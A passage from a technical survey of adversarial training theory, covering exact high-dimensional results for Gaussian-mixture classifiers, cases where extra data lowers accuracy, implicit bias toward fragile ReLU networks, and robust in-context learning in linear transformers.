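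In the maximum-margin solution, only about 40% of the examples influence the classifier, and training on 2d examples does no better than averaging 0.5d. Once the data are no longer robustly separable, a larger budget leaves more examples short of the margin, where the hinge loss has a steepness of 1. At ε = 1, about 91% of the examples have some influence and n_eff is 1.76d. When ε reaches √(‖μ‖₂² + 1/α), which is 1.22 here, the attack penalty outweighs any gain from fitting the data, so the best w is zero. Just below that value, all examples have equal influence, so adversarial training gives the same classifier as averaging, with a standard accuracy of 79.3%.

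Since n_eff can't exceed n, no choice of convex loss or training budget beats averaging in this setting. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also found that averaging, a form of linear discriminant analysis, had better robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks. Adversarial training improves standard accuracy because it corrects the unregularised loss's excessive reliance on a minority of examples. A large ridge penalty would do the same, so the gain is not evidence of a benefit from robustness itself.

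### ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training

ℓ∞ training has the same benefit but also a cost. If the entries of μ are normally distributed, the trained weights behave, up to scale, like the result of two operations: estimating μ as accurately as n_eff averaged examples would allow, then soft-thresholding the estimate at ε. Here n_eff has the same formula as before. The soft-thresholding discards information that is useful on clean data.

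For α = 2, the data are robustly separable up to a budget of about 0.44/√d. In that range, n_eff barely changes while the share of weights set to zero rises to 20%, so standard accuracy falls slightly, from 71.8% to 71.5%. The fall is larger when data are scarce. With α = 0.5, standard accuracy falls from 68.0% without adversarial training to 67.1% at a budget of 1/√d and 64.8% at 2/√d.

Past the threshold, n_eff rises quickly, from 0.5d to about 1.05d at a budget of 0.84/√d, and standard accuracy rises with it. But by a budget of 1.3/√d about 68% of the weights are zero, and the information lost with them outweighs further gains in n_eff. Standard accuracy therefore falls, rises and falls again as the budget grows, which Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found surprising. With more data the estimate of μ is already good, so a larger n_eff helps less and the peak comes at a smaller budget.

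ℓ1 attacks lead to a similar curve by a different route. The dual norm is now the size of the largest weight, so adversarial training caps the large weights instead of removing the small ones. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi again found that standard accuracy falls while the data are robustly separable, then rises, then falls. Capping is essential against these attacks. In high dimension the largest of d normally distributed weights is many times the typical size, and an ℓ1 attacker can spend the whole budget on that one coordinate. The robust accuracy of plain averaging therefore tends to zero in this limit, while adversarial training keeps a useful level.

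### The training budget and the gap to the optimal robust classifier

Taheri and colleagues derived similar results at about the same time. Like Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's, their theory covers any convex, decreasing loss, but their numerical results all use the hinge loss. They add a ridge penalty, so one set of equations works on both sides of the separability threshold. They also allow more general covariances than Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, who require μ to be an eigenvector of Σ. However, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove where the separability threshold lies, while Taheri and colleagues only conjecture that it exists.

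Taheri and colleagues also compare adversarial training with the optimal robust classifier. In their ℓ∞ results for the mixture, both standard and robust error fall as α grows, with a second sharp drop just after the separability threshold, and the robust error approaches the lowest possible value. For ℓ2 attacks with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, they prove that the robust error converges to this value as α tends to infinity, for any training and test budgets between 0 and 1. This is expected for spherical clouds, because every such budget leads to the direction of μ when data are unlimited.

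With limited data, the best training budget is usually larger than the attacker's. Taheri and colleagues found that a larger training budget always helped against ℓ2 attacks on the mixture. In the example with α = 2, robust accuracy against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 is 53.1% after standard training, 57.6% after training with the matching budget, and 61.7% after training with a budget of 1. Someone who knew μ would reach 69.1%.

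Against ℓ∞ attacks, the best training budget is finite and falls as α grows. In the soft-thresholding picture, this is because noise makes many weights too large when samples are few, so removing the ones that help the attacker takes a higher threshold. A larger budget also spreads influence over more examples. With unlimited data, neither reason for a larger budget applies, and training with the attacker's own budget soft-thresholds μ at exactly the right level. For α = 2 and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.6/√d, the alternatives compare as follows.

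| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.6/√d | 59.9% |
| Averaging | 63.2% |
| Adversarial training, budget 1.3/√d | 64.4% |
| Averaging, then soft-thresholding at 0.9/√d | 66.3% |
| Optimal robust classifier, μ known | 72.2% |

By the argument of Bhagoji and colleagues, the fifth row is the best any learner can do given only that the entries of μ are normal with variance 1/d. Adversarial training with a well-chosen budget comes within 2 points of it. With a training budget equal to the attacker's, the natural choice, adversarial training does worse than averaging. It does better than averaging once the attacker's budget exceeds about 0.77/√d. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi report a crossover of this kind for every α they tried.

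Taheri and colleagues also analyse a model in which all inputs come from one Gaussian centred at zero and a rule assigns the labels, for example by the sign of θ·x for a fixed vector θ. In their experiments with this sign rule, adversarial training did not noticeably lower the robust error at a fixed α, although more data did. The benefits seen in the mixture therefore don't necessarily carry over to other simple models.

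### Which directions are cheap to defend

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, draw inputs from a single Gaussian throughout and label each by the sign of θ₀·x, possibly with noise. They let the attack and training budgets vary by direction independently of each other, so the model can be used to study which directions to defend. They split the robust error into the standard error and the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right on clean data but wrong under attack.

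Tanner and colleagues prove that when all features are of one type and data are plentiful, adversarial training changes both the standard and the robust error by at most a constant divided by α. Every training budget then leads to nearly the same direction, θ₀.

With two types of features, one more robust than the other, the choice of defence affects the error even with unlimited data. Shifting protection towards the less robust features raises the standard error and lowers the boundary error. Tanner and colleagues prove that a small shift lowers the sum of the two errors if the attacker's budget is small enough. They also find that spreading protection evenly works well, since the less robust features are affected most anyway.

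How much accuracy a defence sacrifices depends mainly on the direction of the attack relative to θ₀. If the attack acts mostly in directions orthogonal to θ₀, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy, because weights in those directions don't help predict the label. If the attack acts along θ₀, the classifier needs the same weights that the attacker exploits. The robust error is then lowest at one particular training budget, which has to be found by validation.

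Tanner and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training is equivalent to a ridge penalty. When they tuned the ridge penalty to minimize standard error at each training budget, the error still depended on the budget. In the spherical mixture under ℓ2 attacks, by contrast, a large ridge penalty leads to averaging at any training budget. For small budgets, they derived an approximation in which adversarial training acts as two penalties, one proportional to the length of w and the other to the square of that length, where length is measured in the norm used for training.

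### The choice of regulariser

A penalty other than ridge can also help. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) studies the choice of penalty in the proportional limit, again with one Gaussian and a labelling rule. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) focuses on attacks that leave the true label unchanged and recommends penalising the dual norm of the attack, which means an ℓ1 penalty for an ℓ∞ attacker.

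The mixture equations show how much the choice of penalty can matter when data are scarce. At α = 0.5 and ‖μ‖₂ = 1, without adversarial training, many classifiers separate the training set, and a tiny penalty determines which one training selects. A ridge penalty selects a classifier with 68.0% standard accuracy and 49.6% robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6/√d. An ℓ1 penalty selects one with 64.6% standard accuracy and 54.0% robust accuracy. Keeping the ridge penalty and training adversarially with a budget of 1/√d raises robust accuracy to 52.7%, a smaller gain than switching to the ℓ1 penalty.

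### How the error changes during training

All these results describe the end of training, after the algorithm has converged on a fixed dataset. Sabelli (2026) tracks the error during training in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*. The training method is one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which draws a fresh example at each step, applies the worst ℓ2 attack to it and slightly adjusts w. The data come from a mixture of two Gaussians, whose covariances may differ but must share the same eigenvectors.

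Each step has a size of γ/d, and t is the number of steps divided by d, so t plays the part of α. Sabelli proves that, as d grows, quantities such as the robust loss follow the solution of a system of differential equations, with random deviations that shrink almost as fast as 1/√d. The general system has equations for every eigenvector of the covariances. For two symmetric spherical clouds it collapses to two equations, one for the overlap m = w·μ and one for the length q = ‖w‖₂:

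dm/dt = γ( E[p·y(μ·x)] − ε(m/q)E[p] )

d(q²)/dt = 2γ( E[p·y(w·x)] − εqE[p] ) + γ²E[p²].

As before, p is the steepness of the loss after the attack. The terms with ε come from the attacker and shrink w. The last term is the noise that each new example adds to the weights.

Early in training with a small γ, every example is on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so p = 1. Without an attacker, w is then proportional to the sum of the labelled inputs seen so far, and the equations reproduce the accuracy of averaging. With ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, they give a standard accuracy of about 79% after one pass over 2d examples with small steps, compared with 75.5% for training to convergence on a fixed set of 2d examples.

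Sabelli's most detailed results concern least-squares regression on a single Gaussian instead of classification. In ordinary noiseless least squares, a suitable constant step size brings w steadily closer to the minimiser. Under ℓ2 adversarial training, no constant step size guarantees this, because the attacker keeps the loss above zero even at the best w, so individual examples continue to move w. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves as in standard least squares with a step size and ridge penalty that adapt during training.

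### Where the equations do not apply

The equations for the final error assume the proportional limit and noise of order one, so they don't describe the low-noise scaling of Schmidt and colleagues. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, they also assume that the signal is spread over many coordinates, with typical entries of μ around 1/√d. A mean with one strong coordinate and many weak ones, as in several earlier examples, breaks this assumption because a single coordinate holds a fixed share of the signal as d grows.

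The classifiers have no adjustable threshold, so their boundary always passes through the origin. When the classes are unequal, the optimal robust classifier has a shifted boundary, so this form of adversarial training can't find it with any amount of data.

The formulas may not depend on the noise being Gaussian. Taheri and colleagues repeated their ℓ∞ simulations with noise that was +1 or −1 at random in each coordinate, and the results fell on the same curves. They conjecture that the formulas hold for any noise with similarly thin tails, but have not proved it.

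The restriction to linear classifiers is more serious, because the derivation starts from a closed form for the worst attack, which neural networks lack. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi suggest extending the method to random-features models, which are two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, and Hassani and Javanmard have since done this for regression. Vilucchio and colleagues obtained exact formulas for a classification model in which the classifier sees only transformed versions of hidden variables.

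Exact predictions for one training method don't show what the best method could achieve, even for linear classifiers. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi do not determine the best possible trade-off between standard and robust accuracy at a given α, or whether any form of adversarial training attains it for every attack budget.

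## When extra training data lowers accuracy

Dan and colleagues found mixtures in which more data lowers the standard accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) offer an explanation. Both study adversarial training with a loss simple enough to give an explicit formula for the trained weights.

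### Training with a linear loss

The linear loss is −y(w·x), the negative of the score. It can always be lowered by making w longer, so both papers require every weight to lie between −W and W. Let u be the average of the labelled inputs yᵢxᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, adversarial training maximises

Σⱼ ( uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ| ),

which can be solved one coordinate at a time. If |uⱼ| is larger than ε, the best weight is W with the sign of uⱼ. If |uⱼ| is smaller than ε, any non-zero weight loses more to the attacker than it gains, so the best weight is zero. Training therefore either keeps a coordinate at full weight or drops it.

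Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates with mean 0.1 and σ = 1, and ε = 0.2. Every coordinate helps on clean data, but the attacker can reverse all of them. The sample mean uⱼ has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 25 samples this is 0.2, so 31% of the sample means exceed ε by chance. With 400 samples it is 0.05, and only 2% do.

| Samples | Coordinates kept, right sign | Coordinates kept, wrong sign | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy if trained with ε = 0 |
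|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 382 | 61% | about 0% | 60% |
| 25 | 309 | 67 | 89% | 0.4% | 89% |
| 50 | 240 | 17 | 92% | 3% | 95% |
| 400 | 23 | 0 | 68% | 32% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

When data is scarce, noise can push the sample means of weak but useful coordinates above ε, so training keeps them. As the sample grows, those means settle below ε and training removes the coordinates. After 10,000 samples, every weight is zero and the classifier gives every input the same answer. Training still improves robust accuracy, as intended. Since ε exceeds every mean, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%, and the trained one approaches that limit as its standard accuracy drops sharply.

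With 25 samples or fewer, adversarial training gives slightly higher accuracy on clean data than standard training, because it drops coordinates whose sample means are mostly noise. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi mention that Tsipras and colleagues observed a similar advantage in experiments with very few training examples.

### What the theorems cover

A theorem by Chen and colleagues describes how much higher the standard test loss is for an adversarially trained model than for an ordinarily trained one. When every coordinate has mean μ, this gap first grows with n and then shrinks to zero if ε is below μ, but always grows with n if ε is above μ.

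The gap between the robust and standard models can grow even while the robust model improves. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, ε = 0.05 and W = 1, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 400 raises the average clean score from 62 to 84 with adversarial training and from 68 to 95 with standard training. The gap therefore widens from 6 to 11, but it shrinks to about 1 by 2,000 samples.

Min and colleagues instead study the adversarially trained model's own standard test loss. Their theorem has three regimes:

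- For a weak attacker, with ε below some fixed fraction of the smallest mean, every extra sample lowers the loss.
- For a medium attacker, with ε just below the means, the loss falls, rises and then falls again as n grows. The rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.
- For a strong attacker, with ε at or above the largest mean, the loss rises with every extra sample beyond some n.

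The medium regime rests on a mistake. Both papers use a formula that gives a coordinate with |uⱼ| < ε the weight −W·sign(uⱼ) instead of zero. This is the worst possible choice, because it goes against the data and is also exposed to the attack. With unlimited data and a strong attacker, it would produce a classifier that is wrong on most clean inputs. With the correct weight, a coordinate's average contribution to the clean score is

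Wμ [ Φ((μ − ε)√n/σ) + Φ((μ + ε)√n/σ) − 1 ].

If ε is at most μ, this never falls as n grows, so more data always helps and the medium regime disappears. If ε is larger than μ, it rises until

n = σ² ln((ε + μ)/(ε − μ)) / (2εμ)

and falls from then on. In the example in the table, the turning point is at about 27 samples. Accuracy peaks later, near 50, because dropping coordinates also removes noise. The correction halves the gap of Chen and colleagues at every n, so their two regimes stand.

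Min and colleagues say in the published version that they included the strong regime mainly for completeness, since perturbations in practice don't usually exceed the signal. That is reasonable for the signal as a whole, but in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, most features are individually weaker than the perturbation budget, while one strong feature survives the attack.

### Changing the weight bound and the loss

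An earlier example has this structure, with one coordinate of mean 2, 400 coordinates of mean 0.1, and ε = 0.2. The theorem of Min and colleagues doesn't cover it, because ε lies between the means. Under their weight bound, a weak coordinate that barely passes the threshold gets the same weight as the strong one. Standard accuracy is 86% with 50 samples, drops to 81% with 300, and reaches 97.7% once there are enough samples for the classifier to ignore all the weak coordinates.

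If we bound the Euclidean length of w instead of each individual weight, linear-loss training soft-thresholds u at ε, so a coordinate just above the threshold gets a very small weight. Standard accuracy is then 98.1% with 50 samples, 97.8% with 300 and 97.7% with unlimited data. Extra data still lowers accuracy, but by less than half a point, so the large dip came from the bound on individual weights.

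The length bound does less to prevent the collapse in the first example, where accuracy still falls from 87% at 50 samples to 64% at 400.

Extra data can also lower accuracy under the logistic loss with no bound on the weights. The logistic objective is convex, and its slope at w = 0 depends on the data only through u. All-zero weights are therefore optimal exactly when no sample mean exceeds ε in absolute value, the same condition as for the linear loss. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, logistic training on a single sample gives a standard accuracy of about 62%. With 2,000 samples, it almost certainly returns zero weights.

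Between these extremes the two losses can differ a lot, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi stress. When the budget leaves part of the signal intact, the exact hinge-loss error curves in the previous section fall as the training set grows.

Min and colleagues also tried other losses. In one dimension with μ = σ = 1, they chose the threshold that made the fewest errors on the attacked training data. As n grew, the standard error rose when ε was above 1, fell when ε was at most 0.5, and rose and then fell when ε was between 0.7 and 1. Something like a medium regime may therefore exist for losses other than the linear loss.

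The support vector machine experiment is weaker evidence. With two coordinates of mean 1, the test hinge loss rose with n at ε = 0.7, even though ε was smaller than the mean. But the hinge loss depends on the length of w as well as its direction. By symmetry, the classifier converges to the direction of μ, so its error rate approaches 7.9%, the lowest possible, even if the hinge loss rises.

They also prove a result about error rates in a toy model where the data consist of pairs of points with opposite labels. If the perturbation budget is larger than the distance between the two points in a pair, protecting one forces the classifier to mislabel the other. Each newly sampled pair therefore adds an error, and the error rate on unperturbed data rises towards 50%.

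### When more data shrinks the trade-off

In these examples of falling accuracy, the most accurate classifier isn't robust, and extra data moves adversarial training away from it. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied a case in which the best predictor is both accurate and robust, so any trade-off must come from having too little data.

The main example is a regression problem. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so a small change to a whole-number input doesn't change the correct output. Standard training on a few points finds a straight line, which is right at every whole number. Adversarial training must also keep the prediction flat around each training point. This produces a staircase, which with few samples is badly wrong at steps that have no training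 data.

In simulations, the difference in standard error (error on unperturbed inputs) between adversarial and standard training shrank as the sample size n grew, and adversarial training eventually did better. When the correct output was the same for every input, the robust predictor was also simple, and adversarial training helped at every sample size.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows when extra data increases error in linear regression without noise. Training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Suppose there are three weights, the true values of the first two are 1 and 0, and a single training point determines only the third. Training on that point alone leaves the first two weights at zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, changes both to 0.5, which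 halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second. If the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

The harm occurs because training minimises the length of w, while the test error depends on the directions in which inputs vary. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding correct examples can't raise the standard error if the inputs vary equally in all directions. It also can't if the training points and their perturbations together span the whole space, because the data then determine w completely. The gap that Chen and colleagues found for ε below μ also disappears with enough data.

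On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by less as they used more of the labelled images. They expect the loss to vanish with enough data, but this is an extrapolation. Even with the full training set, standard accuracy was 87.3% after adversarial training and 95.2% after standard training.

Their remedy is robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues' method for using unlabelled data. A standard model labels the data, and a second model is then adversarially trained with those labels. In noiseless regression, they prove that the second model's standard error is never higher than the first's, and that its robust error is no higher than its standard error. With 500,000 unlabelled images, the method raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. The proof assumes that some predictor is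 both accurate and robust. No such predictor exists in the example with 1,000 weak coordinates, so unlabelled data couldn't remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness there.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In the results so far, adversarial training has lowered only standard accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows that with few samples it can also lower robust accuracy, even when the perturbation budget used in training matches the attacker's.

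In this model, the first coordinate is the label times r/2, with no noise, and the other d − 1 coordinates are pure noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

When r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50 and the noise has standard deviation 1, some direction of pure noise separates the two classes of training points with a margin of about 4.4. This happens because the 50 points are so far apart in the 999 noise dimensions. The signal direction separates them with a margin of 6. The maximum-margin classifier weights the two directions in proportion to their margins. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 cuts the signal margin to 1.5 but doesn't change the noise margin, so the classifier relies mostly on noise.

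| Training budget | Weight on signal : weight on noise direction | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, attack budget 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 : 4.4 | above 99.99% | 98% |
| 3 | 3 : 4.4 | above 99.99% | 85% |
| 4.5 | 1.5 : 4.4 | 98% | 70% |

Clarysse and colleagues prove that when n < d − 1, robust error in this model rises steadily with the training budget for every attack budget below r/2. The same holds for small ℓ1 attacks, because an ℓ1 attacker puts the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight, which here is the signal coordinate. By contrast, ℓ2 adversarial training does not change the direction of w on robustly separable data.

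More data reduces the harm because many points are harder to separate using noise. With 200 samples, the noise margin is about 2, and training with the matching perturbation budget gives about 87% robust accuracy.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks and visible attacks that hide or distort the object. When the attacker could place a 2 × 2 black mask on a CIFAR-10 image, adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than standard training on small subsets of the data but higher on large ones. When the attacker could darken or brighten the bird in photographs of water birds and land birds, adversarial training hurt with fewer than about 200 images. Against motion blur it hurt with 20 images but helped with 50. Stopping training early didn't remove the effect, and weaker attacks during training gave better results than stronger ones.

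They suspect that robust self-training and similar remedies may not work against such attacks, because the attacker targets all the features that matter. They did not test this thoroughly.

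## What neural networks learn from Gaussian clusters

In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, ordinary training found a robust classifier and adversarial training made it less robust. Ordinary training can also fail, producing a fragile neural network when a robust one exists. Showing that the training is at fault, and not the data, requires a mixture whose classes are far enough apart that a robust network must exist.

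In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) use a mixture of K equally likely Gaussian clusters, each labelled +1 or −1, so a class consists of many clusters. The cluster centres have equal length and are nearly orthogonal. Dividing all inputs by √d gives the centres length 1, which puts any two of them about √2 apart. The noise is spherical, with standard deviation σ in each direction after this rescaling, so a point typically lies a distance λ = σ√d from its centre. Frei and colleagues allow λ up to 1. Even at λ = 1, the noise in any single direction is tiny, with σ = 0.01 for d = 10,000.

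### Two accurate networks, one of them fragile

A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

and answers with the sign of f(x). Each term is a neuron, which stays silent unless wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive.

The robust network that Frei and colleagues construct has one neuron per cluster. Each neuron's bias bⱼ is negative, so the neuron activates only for inputs from its own cluster. They prove that flipping the network's predicted label takes an ℓ2 perturbation larger than 1/8. When there is little noise, the perturbation needed is actually about 0.71, half the distance between two cluster centres.

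A second network has only two neurons that matter, one for each class. The first neuron's weights are the sum of all the positive centres, and the second's are the sum of all the negative centres. At a positive centre the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, so this network also classifies it correctly. But an attacker can reduce the score from 1 to 0 by moving the input by 1/K against the direction of each positive centre and by 1/K in the direction of each negative one. Each of these K shifts lowers the score by 1/K, but the total change has a length of only √K · (1/K) = 1/√K.

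| Clusters K | Attack that defeats the two-neuron network | Attack that defeats the one-neuron-per-cluster network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

With K = 100, d = 10,000 and λ = 1, a typical point still lies about ten standard deviations from the two-neuron network's boundary. Both networks classify clean data almost perfectly, so standard accuracy cannot show which one training has found. With two clusters, one per class, the difference between the networks disappears.

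### Why training merges the clusters

Frei and colleagues prove that ordinary training produces a network about as fragile as the two-neuron network. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under the logistic or exponential loss. If the loss on n training points ever falls below 1/n, then with high probability the final network classifies new points almost perfectly, provided n is at least K(ln d)². But subtracting a single vector from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones flips nearly all of the network's classifications. The vector's length is at most a constant times 1/√K, and the constant grows if one class has very few clusters. The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights.

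Like the fixed shifts in the earlier theorems about two Gaussians, this attack doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it works against every network that training could produce. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had found the same fragility at the training points when those points are nearly orthogonal, which limits the training set to fewer points than dimensions. The result for clusters covers new test points and much larger training sets.

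The proof relies on an earlier theorem about where gradient flow ends. The weights grow forever, but their direction settles at a stationary point of the problem

minimise the sum of all squared weights and biases, subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This resembles the maximum-margin problem for linear classifiers, and it favours sharing neurons between clusters. With 100 clusters split evenly between the classes, the two-neuron network meets the constraints at the cluster centres with a sum of squares of about 28. A network with one neuron per cluster needs about 447 if each neuron has a bias that keeps it inactive until the input is halfway to its centre. This compares only two networks, but Frei and colleagues show that every stationary point is sensitive to all K cluster directions at once.

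Their conditions seem stricter than the effect requires. For d = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the assumption allows at most 26 exactly orthogonal clusters. At λ = 1, it allows two only once d reaches about 1.4 million. Simulations show the same fragility well outside these conditions.

The theorem also leaves open what the trained network looks like. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that training from very small random weights leads to the same function as the two-neuron network, up to scale, though many neurons may share each of the two directions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of this for gradient descent on only the first layer, with exactly orthogonal centres. Each neuron's weights approach a nearly equal average of the centres in one class. Their analysis covers a finite number of steps, so the fragility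 doesn't require infinitely long training.

Li and colleagues also found that more detailed labels can make the network robust, with the same inputs and optimiser. If each point is labelled with its cluster, and not just its class, the network has to tell the clusters apart. Combining its cluster predictions into a class prediction then gives a classifier whose robustness is of the best possible order. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels improved robustness without adversarial training. Li and colleagues call averaging a principal cause of fragility in deep networks, though this is one of several competing explanations for why attacks on image classifiers succeed.

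### An activation function that keeps clusters apart

Min and Vidal changed the network instead of the labels. Their polynomial ReLU network, or pReLU network, computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)ᵖ / ‖wⱼ‖₂ᵖ⁻¹,

and p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU network without biases. For an input of length 1, each neuron's output is the ReLU output multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A larger p therefore penalises neurons that point only roughly towards the input.

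The power p changes what a neuron learns early in training, when the weights are still very small and mostly rotate. A neuron with positive vⱼ turns to increase the sum of cosᵖ of the angles between its weights and the positive centres it responds to, while negative centres repel it. If there are 50 positive clusters, the cosine of the angle between their average direction and each centre is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14.

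| Direction of the neuron | Sum for p = 1 | Sum for p = 2 | Sum for p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 centres | 7.07 | 1 | 0.14 |
| One centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average direction is much better at p = 1, the two directions are equally good at p = 2, and above 2 each neuron does better by turning towards a single centre.

Raising the power p also weakens attacks on the trained network. Moving an input by 0.01 towards each of 50 negative centres adds 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the negative side when p = 1. When p = 3 and each neuron points at one centre, the same move adds only 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005. The attacker can no longer succeed by combining many small changes and has to make a large change in a few directions.

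Min and Vidal proved only part of this account in 2024. Their 2025 paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proves it in full for p > 2 and exactly orthogonal centres. They first show that under ℓ2 attacks of length √2/2 ≈ 0.71, any classifier's robust error is at least the share of clusters in the smaller class, because an attacker can push points from opposite classes to the boundary between them. As d grows or the noise shrinks, the Bayes classifier can withstand attacks of length arbitrarily close to this limit. It behaves almost exactly like a nearest-centre rule, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict on this mixture.

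They then prove that gradient flow on a pReLU network, with no adversarial examples, reaches a radius of

√2/2 − (a term of order λ^(2/p)).

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- the noise is small, and both the dimension and the number of samples per cluster are at least of order 1/λ²;
- every cluster supplies equally many training points, and the loss is the squared error;
- the initial weights are tiny, with ‖wⱼ‖ = |vⱼ| for every neuron;
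- at least one neuron of the right sign starts clearly closer to each centre than to any other centre of that class, and no neuron starts close to a tie.

Random starting weights violate the last assumption, because in high dimension they are almost equally far from every centre. The bounds also require initial weights with a scale of order λ^(8K), which is 10⁻⁸⁰ for λ = 0.1 and ten clusters. With p = 3, and ignoring hidden constants, the guaranteed radius is positive only if λ is below about 0.07.

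Much weaker conditions are enough in simulations. In the 2024 experiments, with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and random initial weights of about 10⁻⁷, training with p = 1 produced the averaged classifier, and training with p = 3 produced neurons that matched individual centres. In the 2025 paper, with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the pReLU network with p = 3 was nearly optimal, while none of the two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, the tanh network or logistic regression learned a robust classifier. The small initial weights matter because these data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and large initial weights leave the network sensitive to directions outside it, which an attacker can use.

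On these 20 clusters, theory gives a radius of 0.71 for the best classifier, and the linear classifier that adds up the labelled centres has a radius of 0.22. A neural network can represent either classifier, so a trained network's robustness can't be predicted from either radius. Its robustness depends on the activation function, the labels and the initial weights, even when the inputs are the same and standard accuracy is nearly perfect.

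Guarantees about the limit of gradient flow leave open how long training takes to get close to it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a two-neuron ReLU network trained on two points, at −1 and +1 on a line. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the distance therefore takes roughly the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. The pReLU theorem avoids this problem because it uses the squared loss, under which the weights stop growing, and the robust network appears after a time of order log(1/λ).

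Min and Vidal's experiments on real images are encouraging but don't confirm the mechanism. They trained pReLU networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, so that each digit acts as a cluster within a class. As p increased, robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks rose, and standard accuracy rose slightly. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, and robustness also improved on the usual ten-digit task, where the classes have no built-in clusters. Min and Vidal suspect that a larger p keeps the network's internal features more varied. A larger p also helped on photographs from Caltech-256, with the 256 categories grouped arbitrarily into ten classes. In that experiment, the pReLU network's inputs were features from a large pretrained network rather than pixels.

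### Transformers that learn a mixture from the prompt

A transformer can classify data from a new source after reading a few labelled examples in its prompt, called demonstrations, without any change to its weights. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether robustness from earlier training carries over to such new tasks. Each task is a balanced two-class Gaussian mixture, made by applying a random rotation to the same mean μ and covariance Σ, so the model has to infer the rotation from the demonstrations. The attacker can change only the input to be classified, by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, where ε < ‖μ‖₂.

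The transformers in the theorems are linear, meaning that they omit the softmax step of ordinary attention. A suitable one acts on each task as a linear classifier whose weights it computes from the demonstrations. Before rotation, the optimal robust weights are

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

This is the classifier from the theorem on moved means in another form, with τ added to every variance.

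Kumano proves that adversarial training across T tasks, with N clean demonstrations in each, brings the robust error on any new task within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible. This guarantee holds when the model has at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct noise variances among the directions in which μ has a component. Each extra layer lets the model use one more power of Σ in computing its weights. Fewer layers can sometimes be enough, and in a simulation with r = 10, a two-layer model was nearly optimal.

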